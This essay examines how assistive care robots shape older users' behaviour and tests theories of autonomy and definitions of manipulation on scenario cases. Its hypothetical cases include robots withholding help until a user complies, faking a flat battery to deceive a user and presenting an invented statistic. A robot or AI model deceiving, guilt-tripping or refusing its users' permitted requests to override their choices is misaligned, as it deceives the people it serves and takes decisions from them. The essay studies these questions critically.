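# Manipulation and paternalism by assistive robots: when shaping a user's behaviour violates the user's autonomy

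## Assistive robots that set out to change their users' behaviour

An assistive robot helps a person, typically one who is old, ill or disabled, with daily living, health or rehabilitation. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, or support the person's own movements. For example, an arm on a wheelchair can pick up a cup at the user's command. Socially assistive robots help by talking, displaying expressions and keeping people company. One of them is Robin, a mobile robot from Expper Technologies. It helps staff in around 30 hospitals, dental clinics and adult care facilities to keep patients calm and cooperative, according to Wessling (2026) in *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*. The two groups overlap, as Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, a review of 248 publications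 on the care of older people. For example, a robot that brings a glass of water can also urge its user to drink it.

Behaviour-shaping is anything a robot does, by design or through learning, to change what its user does. Examples include urging someone to drink, keeping a patient cooperative, reminding a user to take a pill and refusing to fetch a biscuit. Calling an action behaviour-shaping does not imply that it is wrong.

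*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) describes how people who become frail can no longer do everything that living at home requires. Relatives and paid carers have traditionally helped them, and a robot could also help by doing whatever the person finds hard. But people who stop doing things may lose the ability to do them, so a robot that always obeys might shorten the time its user can stay at home. This risk is an argument for designing home robots that try to change their users' behaviour.

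### The ACCOMPANY project

Much of what follows draws on ACCOMPANY (Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years), a European research project that took this worry seriously. The University of Hertfordshire led the project from October 2011 to September 2014. Its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's project database, lists a total cost of about €4.8 million, of which the European Union paid about €3.7 million.

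The partners adapted the Care-O-bot 3, an upright robot from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA. It drives around the home, grasps objects, carries them on a tray and takes commands through a tablet. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, add that its programmers can make it speak, learn a person's daily routine, give reminders and call for help after a fall. The software uses cameras and sensors around the home to track where the user is and what she has been doing.

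The intended user was an older person, often living alone, whose body was failing more than her mind. Sorell and Draper, the project's ethicists, have in mind people who may be much less mobile than they were at 40 or 50 but who still meet the legal standards for making a will, signing a contract or deciding about their own welfare. Such people have decision-making capacity, meaning that they can understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. The most familiar reason for overruling someone, that she cannot decide for herself, therefore does not apply to them.

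According to its CORDIS description, the project's aims included "re-enablement", meaning care that restores a person's ability to do things instead of doing them for her. Bedaf and colleagues compare the robot to a white cane, which lets a blind person get round obstacles rather than clearing them away. They say a re-enablement coach should encourage a user to do whatever she still can, and step in only where she cannot.

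That is hard because the right response to a command such as "Bring me some water" depends on who gives it. Bedaf and colleagues imagine one user who is recovering from a temporary difficulty, another who will never again manage the task alone, and a third who needs help on some days but would do better without it on others. So the robot has to monitor, interpret and in some sense decide, and its decision may go against what the user has just requested.

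ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report* records 101 user tests at sites in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but acknowledges that the robot was still far from able to work on its own in an older person's daily life. The project's cases are therefore best read as realistic stories about a machine that was only partly built. Sorell and Draper doubted that a large, expensive, many-purpose robot was the right form for machine care at all, and thought a mix of simpler devices was more likely.

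### The face on the tablet

A team led by Patrizia Marti at the University of Siena did build one part of the design, the tablet's display, which had a face. *Conceptual Framework for Social and Emphatic Behaviour for Robot Companion* (Marti, Stienstra and colleagues, 2014) describes a screen that offered the user actions the robot could perform at that moment, such as turning off a lamp or bringing water. The designers laid a mask over these options. It resembled goggles with movable eyelids, and its outline changed to look angry, surprised or curious. They took the expressions partly from the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six basic emotions.

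The design called for software to compute the mask's expression from inputs such as the battery's charge and the light in the room, and from how roughly the user handled the tablet and how often she had ignored the robot that day. The robot had no feelings, and Marti and colleagues themselves write of the mask "pretending to express the robot's emotional state".

*Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes a robot whose facial expression changed in response to events and to the user's behaviour. It looked happy when a parcel was due and sad when the user did not drink from a bottle of water after being prompted. She could summon the robot urgently by squeezing a tablet, a function called "squeeze-me", and the robot looked annoyed if she used this for everything instead of only for urgent needs. Part of the reasoning was that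 a person who sees few other people may lose touch with ordinary norms of politeness and patience, and that a mildly irritated robot could help her keep them.

Marti's team also worked on a "moody" response to squeezing. In the plain version, a harder squeeze brought the robot faster. In the moody version, the link between squeeze and response would change during the day and sometimes reverse, so that the user had to adjust her behaviour. The designers illustrate this with a short story told by an older person who has been summoning the robot all day. By evening, the robot turns its back. The user, too weak to manage alone, apologises for having treated it like a slave and promises to ask gently. The designers present this as a way of building empathy, but the user is also apologising in order to be helped to bed.

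The evidence on the mask is limited. Sixty people watched videos of the robot with and without the moving face and filled in a questionnaire. They preferred the version with the face, and some described feeling emotionally involved. Their answers are little evidence of how people would feel about living with the face, and no evidence of whether a sad expression gets anyone to drink more water.

### Means of influence, from mild to severe

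A robot of this kind can act on its user's behaviour in at least seven ways. Roughly in order of pressure:

- It can *inform* her, for instance by displaying how long she has been sitting, and leave the rest to her.
- It can *remind* her to do something at the time when it needs doing, such as taking an antibiotic. Frequent repetition turns a reminder into nagging.
- It can *show emotion*, as the sad and annoyed masks do. This adds no new fact about her health. It relies on her readiness to respond to a face.
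- It can *arrange the options*. The ACCOMPANY tablet drew the likeliest action largest, so that "Bring me water" grew on the screen when the user had not drunk for some hours. The design also left out actions that the software rated as unwanted, such as making coffee with milk for someone who takes it black.
- It can *withhold help*, which means refusing or delaying a service that it could perform, in order to change what she does.
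- It can *alert a third party*, such as a daughter or a nurse, whether or not she wants them to know.
- It can *physically prevent* her from doing something, by standing in her way or locking a door. A block on a website has much the same effect, since it puts the act out of reach.

The interventions are ordered by how much choice they leave the user. After a reminder or a sad look from the robot, she can still do what she intended with no extra effort, though perhaps with less peace of mind. If the robot withholds help, she must either put more effort into her original choice or change her behaviour to get the help back. An alert involves other people, who have their own views about what she should do, and a locked door prevents her from acting on her choice.

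This order is only rough, though. A robot's disappointed face every hour may weigh more on someone who lives alone than a single telephone call to her son. Refusing to fetch a drink is serious only if the user cannot walk to the kitchen herself. Severity also depends on how the robot carries out the action. In one movement that Marti and colleagues designed to get a person out of a chair, the robot partly blocks his way, then makes room as soon as he begins to rise. This is technically physical obstruction, but most people would mind it less than being refused a glass of water.

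Draper and Sorell arrange the interventions in their study on a similar scale, from reminders to take medication, through encouragement towards healthier habits, to a robot that will not serve a rude user. How well the robot understands the situation seems to matter as well as how forcefully it intervenes. According to ACCOMPANY's final report, the people consulted thought a bossy but ignorant robot was unacceptable, while a bossy but considerate one would be all right.

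### Four cases

Draper and Sorell wrote scenarios about Nina, Marie and Louis, among others, and presented them to 21 focus groups of older people and their carers in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The Emma case comes from the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots.

Nina is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. She has recovered the use of her arm, but she has become irritable, shouts at her daughter and has driven away two cleaners, though she is usually polite to her friends. Her Care-O-bot will not do things for her when she asks sharply, and it withholds help until she says please and thank you; she is furious and wants it reprogrammed. (The focus groups divided over whether she was right.)

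In the scenario that the groups discussed, Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. Walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, so she has the robot bring her drinks, ignores its invitations to walk to the window, and tells her nurse that she moves more than she does. Draper and Sorell suggest that the robot might limit how often it fetches a drink, so that she walks to the kitchen herself, provided she always has enough to drink within reach. The scenario did not include this limit.

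Louis is 75, plays poker online through the robot and uses it to monitor his blood pressure. He falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and does not let the robot tell his family. His relatives want it reprogrammed to block the poker and report every fall.

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink* (2015) reports a poll on whether a care robot should obey Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, when she tells it to bring her an alcoholic drink. Emma is too frail to fetch things or cook for herself, so the robot does both in her house. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking before her condition gets worse. Respondents' answers varied with who owned the robot.

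The cases differ in whose interests the robot would serve, and this will affect the verdict. Marie's robot would act for the sake of her leg, and Emma's for her health. Nina's manners matter to Nina, who may lose her helpers, but they matter at least as much to her daughter and the cleaners. Louis's relatives want to keep him and his money safe, and presumably also to relieve their own worry.

The users may also differ in how much control they have over their behaviour. Draper and Sorell deliberately left it unclear whether Nina can help being rude, since a stroke can change a person's temper. Emma's addiction raises a similar doubt about how freely she is choosing. Nothing in the stories of Marie and Louis suggests that they fail to understand what they are doing. They put comfort, privacy or a game of cards ahead of what their nurse or family would prefer.

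The users also depend on the robot to very different degrees. Marie can reach the kitchen, though with some pain and fear. Emma cannot fetch the drink herself, so if the robot refuses and nobody else brings it, she does not drink at all.

Two questions arise in each of these homes. The first is what makes an influence on the user manipulative or coercive, as opposed to helpful, persistent or merely annoying. The second is what, if anything, could justify the influence. Possible justifications include her health in five years' time, the interests of the people around her, and her own agreement when the robot arrived. The questions need separate answers, because a threat might be justified if enough depends on it, and a gentle, well-meant influence that nobody would call a threat might still wrong the user.

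## Autonomy: what the user stands to lose

Whether an influence wrongs Nina or Marie depends partly on what it takes from her. The usual answer is her autonomy, meaning that she governs her own life by her own values and decisions. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) similarly describes autonomous people as able to make their own decisions and carry them out to reach their goals. People also use "autonomy" to mean independence, decision-making capacity or the feeling of being in control. A robot can give someone more of one of these and less of another.

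### Independence, capacity and the feeling of control

Independence is the ability to do things without help. A man who cannot move his arms might eat with a robot arm but still decide what goes on the spoon, when each bite comes and when to stop. He is not independent at meals, but he has as much autonomy over them as anyone else.

Now suppose Marie's robot pretends its battery is flat whenever she asks for a drink. She walks to the kitchen unaided, as her nurse hoped she would. Her independence may well grow, since she is using her legs again. But she is acting on a false belief, which the robot gave her to get round a decision she had already made.

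Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, distinguish whether a person can do something alone (independence) from the person's reasons for choosing to do it (autonomy). Janssen and Schadenberg (2024), in *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being*, make the same distinction using self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Under that theory, people can act autonomously while depending on others, and even while complying with others' wishes. So a re-enablement robot could meet its target of getting a user to do more for herself and still reduce her autonomy.

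Decision-making capacity is specific to a particular decision and can change during the day. Someone may be able to choose what to have for lunch but be unable to decide about an operation, or may lose by evening the capacity she had that morning. Legal tests of capacity vary, but they generally set a threshold, and a person who meets it may decide for herself, even if she decides foolishly.

People can have the capacity to make a decision but never get the chance to make it. Pareto and Coeckelbergh imagine a care home where a robot dresses physically disabled residents every day by default, to suit the home's timetable. The residents are capable of deciding whether to get dressed at seven, but nobody asks them. They have capacity but lack autonomy and independence in dressing, and presumably feel little control.

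A user who lacks the capacity to understand or weigh a decision cannot govern that part of her life by making it, although her helpers can still respect what she cares about. Li discusses a robot that stops its user from leaving a building for her own safety, and suggests that handing over the decision can enhance the autonomy of a person who cannot decide safely, even as it threatens her freedom to decide. The claim that it enhances her autonomy seems doubtful, because keeping her inside may protect her ability to run her life later but gives her no more control over it at the time.

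Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. People can have this feeling when they lack control. The ACCOMPANY tablet left out actions that its software rated as unwanted, and a user choosing from the shortened list might have felt fully in control. Conversely, someone who sets up a robot to run her house by her own rules, and then forgets about it, may feel little control over what it does on a given afternoon.

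### Endorsement: Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin

Philosophers disagree about what it means to govern one's own life, and so about what a robot violates when it interferes. One influential answer starts from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts who both give in to their craving. The unwilling addict wishes the craving did not move him, while the willing addict is content that it does.

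In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He also requires "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the reflection itself, for example by hypnosis or deception. On this account, a robot violates a user's autonomy if it makes her act against what she endorses on reflection, or if it interferes with that reflection.

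If Nina regrets each outburst, she resembles the unwilling addict, and her robot's rule about saying please may help her to live as she wants by checking her temper. If she thinks the cleaners deserved it, the robot is making her act out manners she rejects. The scenario leaves this open, but her fury at the rule is good evidence that she rejects the method, whatever she thinks of politeness. Wanting to control her temper would not amount to consenting to the rule.

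In self-determination theory, autonomy comes in degrees. Nina might say please because the robot will not otherwise bring the tea, because she would feel ashamed not to, because she has decided that courtesy keeps her cleaners from quitting, or because courtesy is part of the person she wants to be. Psychologists call these external, introjected, identified and integrated regulation, and treat the later ones as more autonomous. The robot's rule directly produces only external regulation. Janssen and Schadenberg report strong evidence that more autonomous motivation goes with greater well-being, and they expect that tightly controlled motivation will not foster it. If they are right, Nina's robot might improve her manners without improving her well-being much.

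Endorsement accounts face a difficulty because someone else can produce the endorsement. A robot that influenced Nina for long enough might change her higher-order desires along with her behaviour, so that she endorsed the new behaviour. Dworkin's condition of procedural independence should rule this out, but applying it requires some way to tell subversion from ordinary persuasion or education.

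### The history of a desire: Christman

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman answers by looking at how the desire came about. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that disable it. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire when she considered its history.

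Six months later, Nina might say please without thinking and no longer mind the rule. On an endorsement account, there is little wrong with this, provided that her ability to reflect is intact. Christman would have her look back at how the habit formed. On his view, her new manners are her own if she thinks that she was dreadful and somebody had to stop her, but not if she feels that a machine has trained her like a dog, even if she finds them useful.

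It helps that the rule operates openly, because Nina knew what was happening and could object. If the robot had instead secretly slowed down whenever she raised her voice, she might have developed the same manners without knowing why, and so had no opportunity to resist.

The test applies to her temper as well. If the stroke made her irritable, then her shouting also comes from a process she had no say in and might well reject. Christman's account can therefore cast doubt on the autonomy of both the rude Nina and the reformed one. It is less useful for judging the robot's first day, when Nina has formed no new desire and says the word because she wants tea. Any wrong at that stage lies in the pressure on her action, which a theory about the origin of desires does not directly address.

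### Relational autonomy: Mackenzie, Stoljar and Li

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman focus on the person's own attitudes. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection by feminist philosophers, edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, uses its title phrase for a family of views that start from people's social relationships. On some of these views, relationships help people develop and keep the abilities they need to govern themselves. On others, a person must also have a certain standing, such as self-respect or freedom from oppressive norms. Broadly, these views hold that a relationship undermines someone's autonomy when it wears down her ability or confidence to speak for herself.

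Pirhonen, Melkas and colleagues (2019), in *Could robots strengthen the sense of autonomy of older people*, describe one way a person could lose autonomy. Respect and esteem from other people support self-respect and self-esteem, and someone who has lost these altogether may be unable to act effectively among others.

Li criticises the individualistic idea of autonomy in value sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology from the start, and proposes designing elderly care robots for relational autonomy instead. She also considers carers' autonomy, which much of the literature overlooks. A carer she interviewed in a Suzhou nursing home in 2019 recalled a toileting robot that required people to lie still in one position and rubbed their skin. The carers ended up doing the job themselves.

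On this view, Nina's daughter and cleaners matter for their own sakes and also because Nina depends on them to live as she does. If she drives them all away, she will have fewer choices, so a robot that kept the cleaners coming might protect her autonomy. But the same rule treats her like a child who must earn her tea, after a stroke that may already have shaken her confidence. A relational theorist could not judge the rule from the scenario alone, and would need to know how it affects Nina over time.

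This flexibility is also a risk, because a relative who wanted control could describe almost any restriction as support for Nina's relationships. The obvious safeguard is to give the most weight to Nina's own view of those relationships, but then the relational account has to rely on something like endorsement after all.

### Non-domination: Pettit, Pareto and Coeckelbergh

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning at its own discretion and without having to take account of her interests and opinions. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave is unfree because the master could. Someone can also interfere without dominating, if he is properly answerable to the person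 affected.

In another version of Nina's story, she is always polite and the robot never refuses her anything. She acts as she wishes, so there is no failure of endorsement. The rule has not formed any of her desires, so Christman has nothing to examine. A relational theorist might object if Nina began to watch her tone around the machine, but in this version she does not. A republican still objects, because somebody has the standing power to cut off her help under a rule she cannot change.

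That somebody may be her daughter, a care service or the manufacturer. Pareto and Coeckelbergh apply Pettit's idea to socially assistive robots and allow that either the robots or the people in charge of them might interfere. In one of their examples, the data that a home robot gathers expose an older user to more paternalistic interference from doctors and relatives. Louis, whose family wants a report of every fall, is in a similar position.

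So a gentler rule would not solve the problem. Nina needs some control over the rule, such as a way to switch it off or to contest it before someone who has to listen.

A critic might object that every helper can withhold help. Nina's cleaners could walk out, and two have, so this account seems to imply that everyone who relies on others lives under domination. The answer has to rest on Pettit's word "arbitrary", since he counts power as domination only if it is arbitrary. A contract, a complaints procedure or a real alternative limits what a helper can do at will. Nina can look for a third cleaner, but she cannot easily find another robot at teatime. How far she is under someone's power therefore depends on practical details that the scenario does not supply, including who holds the password.

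Pareto and Coeckelbergh think that domination can also come from social structures, with no individual behind it. If care homes organise their mornings around robots that dress residents, the residents may gradually lose other ways of getting dressed. They also warn of "adaptive preferences", which people form by adjusting to a lack of options. An older person might accept a robot because it is better than nothing, and her consent would reflect the shortage of carers more than her values. A simple endorsement test could miss this, since she may sincerely prefer the robot to the only alternative.

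### Who controls the robot, and how it feels

Engineers call a robot autonomous when it acts without moment-to-moment human control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users feel less in charge when a robot is more autonomous in this sense, using a survey of 21 people at an American university. They watched a short video of Stretch, a household robot, and read descriptions of four versions of it. They rated each version from 1 to 5 on six questions about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. The study used a statistical model to estimate what lowered the ratings.

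| Version of the robot | Acts by itself? | Who programs or steers it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Learns from the user's demonstrations | Yes | The user | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote control by an outside professional | No | The professional | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

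Involving a third party lowered the rating by about 2.0 points, and having the robot act by itself lowered it by about 0.9. The two together lowered it by less than their sum. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. The direction of the result supports them, but 2.5 is below the midpoint of the scale, so it is generous to say that this robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency.

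Preferences also changed with the stakes. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants favoured the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would steer themselves first and the fully autonomous one last.

The participants were all between 18 and 34, and they were imagining robots they had not used. Yang and colleagues call for work with physically disabled people, for whom steering a robot through every movement may be exhausting or impossible. The result is still relevant to Nina's case, because it suggests that people may mind a machine acting by itself less than they mind somebody else deciding how it acts.

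### A feeding robot in a Barcelona hospital

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a feeding robot called Nyam in a geriatric and palliative care hospital. Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severely limited upper-body movement, each used it for five afternoon snacks. Three patients started each step with a button and three with a look or an open mouth. The other three used a version that also spoke and showed facial expressions. The version made no noticeable difference to how the meals went.

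The patients could start a spoonful and say when they had had enough, but they had no real control over what they ate, when they ate or who was in the room. At first the robot could manage only skimmed yogurt because custard ran off the spoon, so one man who asked for custard was given yogurt. Setting up the arm usually took about 20 minutes and sometimes 45, occasionally with more than seven people waiting in a small shared room.

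Even so, they spoke very positively in interviews about their autonomy and well-being. Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to the relationships around the robot. The robot brought staff to the bedside, prompted visits from grandchildren and video calls from relatives, and gave patients a part in a project. An 83-year-old man was pleased that people counted on him for such things. An 86-year-old woman said at one point that she did not like the robot, but she wanted to keep eating with it "with all these people".

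Her answer is better evidence that she enjoyed the company than that she gained autonomy. Attention and respect may well support a person's ability to run her own life, as relational theorists hold, but the study does not show that these patients made more of their own decisions. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond favourably to being part of a study (the Hawthorne effect), but think the relationships around the robot still need explaining. Staff and relatives might also become less attentive once the robot was routine and no engineer came with it.

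The study does give a reason not to treat independence as the goal for everyone. A 74-year-old patient who needed help with eating, washing and shaving said he was calm about it, and that what mattered to him was that the person feeding him was comfortable. A robot that pressed him to feed himself would be acting on someone else's idea of a good life.

### What ratings reveal about autonomy

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of human autonomy and sense of agency around robots. Researchers measured autonomy with questionnaires, mostly from self-determination theory. They often measured sense of agency through "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive the gap between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it is. A participant presses a key, hears a tone and estimates the delay. A shorter estimate counts as a stronger sense of agency. None of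 the studies combined the two approaches, so nobody has established whether feeling in control is necessary for acting on one's own values.

Such measures can detect pressure that a designer might overlook. In one study that Glawe and colleagues describe, a delivery robot displayed the path that it predicted an approaching pedestrian would take. The pedestrians' sense of agency fell, even though nobody told them to follow the path. Their sense of agency rose when the robot displayed its own path instead. If Nina's or Marie's sense of agency fell at home, that would be a good reason to look more closely at what the robot was doing.

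A high rating is harder to interpret. Pirhonen and colleagues conducted 165 hours of observation and ten interviews in a Finnish assisted living facility, and found that residents kept a sense of autonomy as their abilities declined. Some lowered their standards for what counted as autonomous or compared themselves with frailer neighbours, and others focused on what they could still do if they wanted to. These may be sensible ways to cope, but they let residents feel as autonomous as before while their actual autonomy shrinks. Marie, fooled by the flat battery, might also report that walking to the kitchen was her own idea.

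A questionnaire can therefore establish more on some accounts of autonomy than on others. Asking Nina whether her actions reflect who she is gives fairly direct evidence of endorsement. It gives weaker evidence about the history of her desires, because she can report only the influences she has noticed. Effects on her confidence and relationships would take months to appear, but most of the studies Glawe and colleagues found used short tasks in a laboratory. A power that nobody has used may not affect her ratings at all. To detect such a power, a researcher would have to find out who can change the robot's settings and what happens when Nina asks for a change.

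## Manipulation: rival definitions tested on robot cases

A robot that pretends its battery is flat and a robot that refuses to bring tea until it hears "please" both interfere with how a user runs her life. Most people would call the pretence manipulative. Whether the refusal is also manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. They agree more about rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving her reasons she can weigh, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Most writers distinguish manipulation from both.

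The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. It opens with ten tactics one person might use on another, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and a threat to sulk. A good definition should cover most of these and leave out ordinary advice.

Four acts by a robot will serve as tests:

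- **The reminder.** At eight in the evening, the robot tells Marie that it is time for her tablet.
- **The sad face.** Marie has drunk nothing since lunch, and the robot's face turns sad.
- **The invented statistic.** The robot tells Marie that 90% of patients with leg ulcers never skip their exercises. Its designers made the figure up.
- **The open refusal.** The robot tells Nina that it will not bring her tea until she says please, and it keeps to this.

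In all four cases, the designers meant to change what the user does, so we can leave aside for now whether a machine without intentions could manipulate anyone.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The person does not notice the influence or cannot discover it, because it relies on her trusting things that she normally has good reason to trust. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a common bias in reasoning or a guilty conscience, but the definition strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation.

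Susser and colleagues motivate the view with two stories about a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, her friends put the finest martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can resist or give in. In the other, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober, which is the better decision by her own standards. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, because she unknowingly carried out their plan. This explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that they have been manipulated.

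The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what an influencer must reveal. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet, for example, doesn't include an explanation of the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it is enough for the average smoker to understand roughly why the warning is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking.

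Nagging and guilt trips are a harder problem. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the aim nor the method, yet people commonly call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that open pressure of this kind is not manipulation. They say an open guilt trip coerces a target who cannot resist it, while a target who can resist but gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. This seems to dismiss the complaint too quickly. Many people who complain of a manipulative relative saw the guilt trip coming and gave in anyway, and they object that the relative deliberately gave them a bad reason.

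### Influence that fails to engage reflection

Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines words and actions as manipulative when they do not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their targets' ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. Under this definition, manipulation need not involve anything hidden. Sunstein is concerned about such influence because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and because the choices it produces may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. His chapter *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

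The word "sufficiently" is a problem in the 2016 version because, as Susser and colleagues point out, how much engagement is enough is itself a question about values. Sunstein allows that it might be right to manipulate a kidnapper to free a victim. But if the treatment is justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, and so was not manipulation.

This definition also faces counterexamples. A picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new and work entirely through fear, but it is not obviously manipulative. Neither is dressing up for a job interview, even though one good suit is little evidence for the impression the applicant hopes to make. If these influences engage reflection enough to avoid counting as manipulation, it is unclear which influences would count.

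Barnhill (2016) also questions the definition, because some responses are appropriately made without deliberation. Nobody deliberates whether to feel sorry for a crying child. Someone who fakes crying therefore need not disturb any deliberation that ought to have taken place, but it is natural to say that he has manipulated the people who comfort him. A robot's sad face invites a similar response.

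### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that norms govern beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. The person should also attend to what matters for the choice. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms".

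This view is attractive because it explains how one manipulator can use so many methods. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions, all of which fall short of an ideal. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the view the most influential account of manipulation but goes on to reject it.

Its supporters disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of what would be a fault. Other philosophers use an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill adds that the resulting fault is typically not in the target's interest. The difference would matter if a hospital passed on the 90% figure in good faith. On Noggle's version, the hospital has not manipulated Marie, although the designers who invented the figure have.

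Pressure is again the counterexample. The victim of emotional blackmail may have only true beliefs about what will happen if she refuses, and her wish to avoid a quarrel may be reasonable. In 2025 Noggle tried to cover such cases by defining manipulation as influence that induces a mistake. On this newer view, manipulative pressure works when the target gives in against her better judgement, which is a different kind of mistake from believing something false. This fits a parent who buys the phone while thinking that he should not. It fits less well if he decides that a quiet evening is worth buying the phone for, since he then seems to have made no mistake even though the nagging was the same.

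### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it but agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. They called such cases manipulation because the doctor has neither persuaded the patient nor made refusal overwhelmingly difficult.

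Michael Kligman and Charles Culver gave a fuller definition in 1992. They held that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead obtains her agreement by "bringing pressure to bear, in a deliberate and calculated way" on whatever parts of her motivation he thinks he can influence. If the incentives are so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist them, the influence is coercion.

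The pressure account covers nagging, peer pressure and threats to sulk, which the other definitions have trouble with. It does not cover misdirection, which need not involve pressure, but most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation takes this form. It may also cover too much. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, a framework for judging influence, describe pressure as attaching costs or offers to a person's choices. They note that employers do this whenever they offer a salary, and that people generally accept it. Joel Rudinow's earlier version (1978) is narrower, counting pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. It is not obvious whether Nina's need for help with her tea is a weakness in this sense.

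### Indifference to reasons

In Michael Klenk's 2022 account, a person manipulates someone, roughly, if he sets out to influence her by some method and disregards whether the method reveals reasons for her to do, think or feel what he wants. Klenk treats this as a kind of negligence. A liar and a nag can both manipulate in this way, since neither need care whether the other person sees why she should comply. The account also applies to people who don't plan to mislead anyone and simply use whatever works.

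The definition may also be too broad. A host who plays cheerful music so that his guests will stay longer probably gives no thought to whether the music reveals a reason to stay, yet calling him manipulative would be odd. Another problem is that two identical acts can get different verdicts depending on what the designers had in mind.

### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Reminder | Sad face | Invented statistic | Open refusal |
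|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Only if Marie misunderstands what the face is or what it is for | Yes | No |
| Failure to engage reflection (Sunstein) | No | Probably, to a small degree | Probably | Probably not |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes, if it is meant to make her feel sorry for the robot or guilty | Yes | No |
| Pressure short of coercion | No, unless it becomes nagging | Yes, mildly | Mostly no | Yes, unless it amounts to coercion |
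| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No, if the designers cared whether it informed her | Yes, if they chose it only because it works | Yes | Depends on what the rule is meant to teach her |

The reminder is the easy case because it is true, and Marie knows its purpose and can ignore it. Only Klenk's account leaves any doubt, because a company might have chosen the wording purely by counting how many people obeyed. That company would be careless about its users, but it is hard to see how a plain and accurate reminder could wrong Marie.

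The invented statistic is manipulative under most of the definitions, for different reasons. The fabrication is hidden, because Marie would not expect a care robot to make up figures. The statistic is also false, and its designers did not care whether it showed her a real reason to exercise. Sunstein's definition fits less well, since Marie might reflect carefully on the figure. But she would be reflecting on a falsehood, and Sunstein distinguishes deception from manipulation while accepting that they overlap.

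The definitions would differ further if the figure were true. Minnesota once encouraged residents to pay their taxes by telling them, truthfully, that 90% already did. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. On the trickery account, a true figure is unobjectionable unless the aim is to make people give it too much weight. If most patients with leg ulcers really did keep up their exercises, this would be useful for Marie to know, because it would show that people in her position can manage them.

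The definitions also differ on whether Marie has to believe the robot. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation has to succeed, so if Marie dismisses the figure, nobody has manipulated her. They would still call the tactic a "manipulative practice", meaning one that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Noggle's definition covers the attempt even if it fails.

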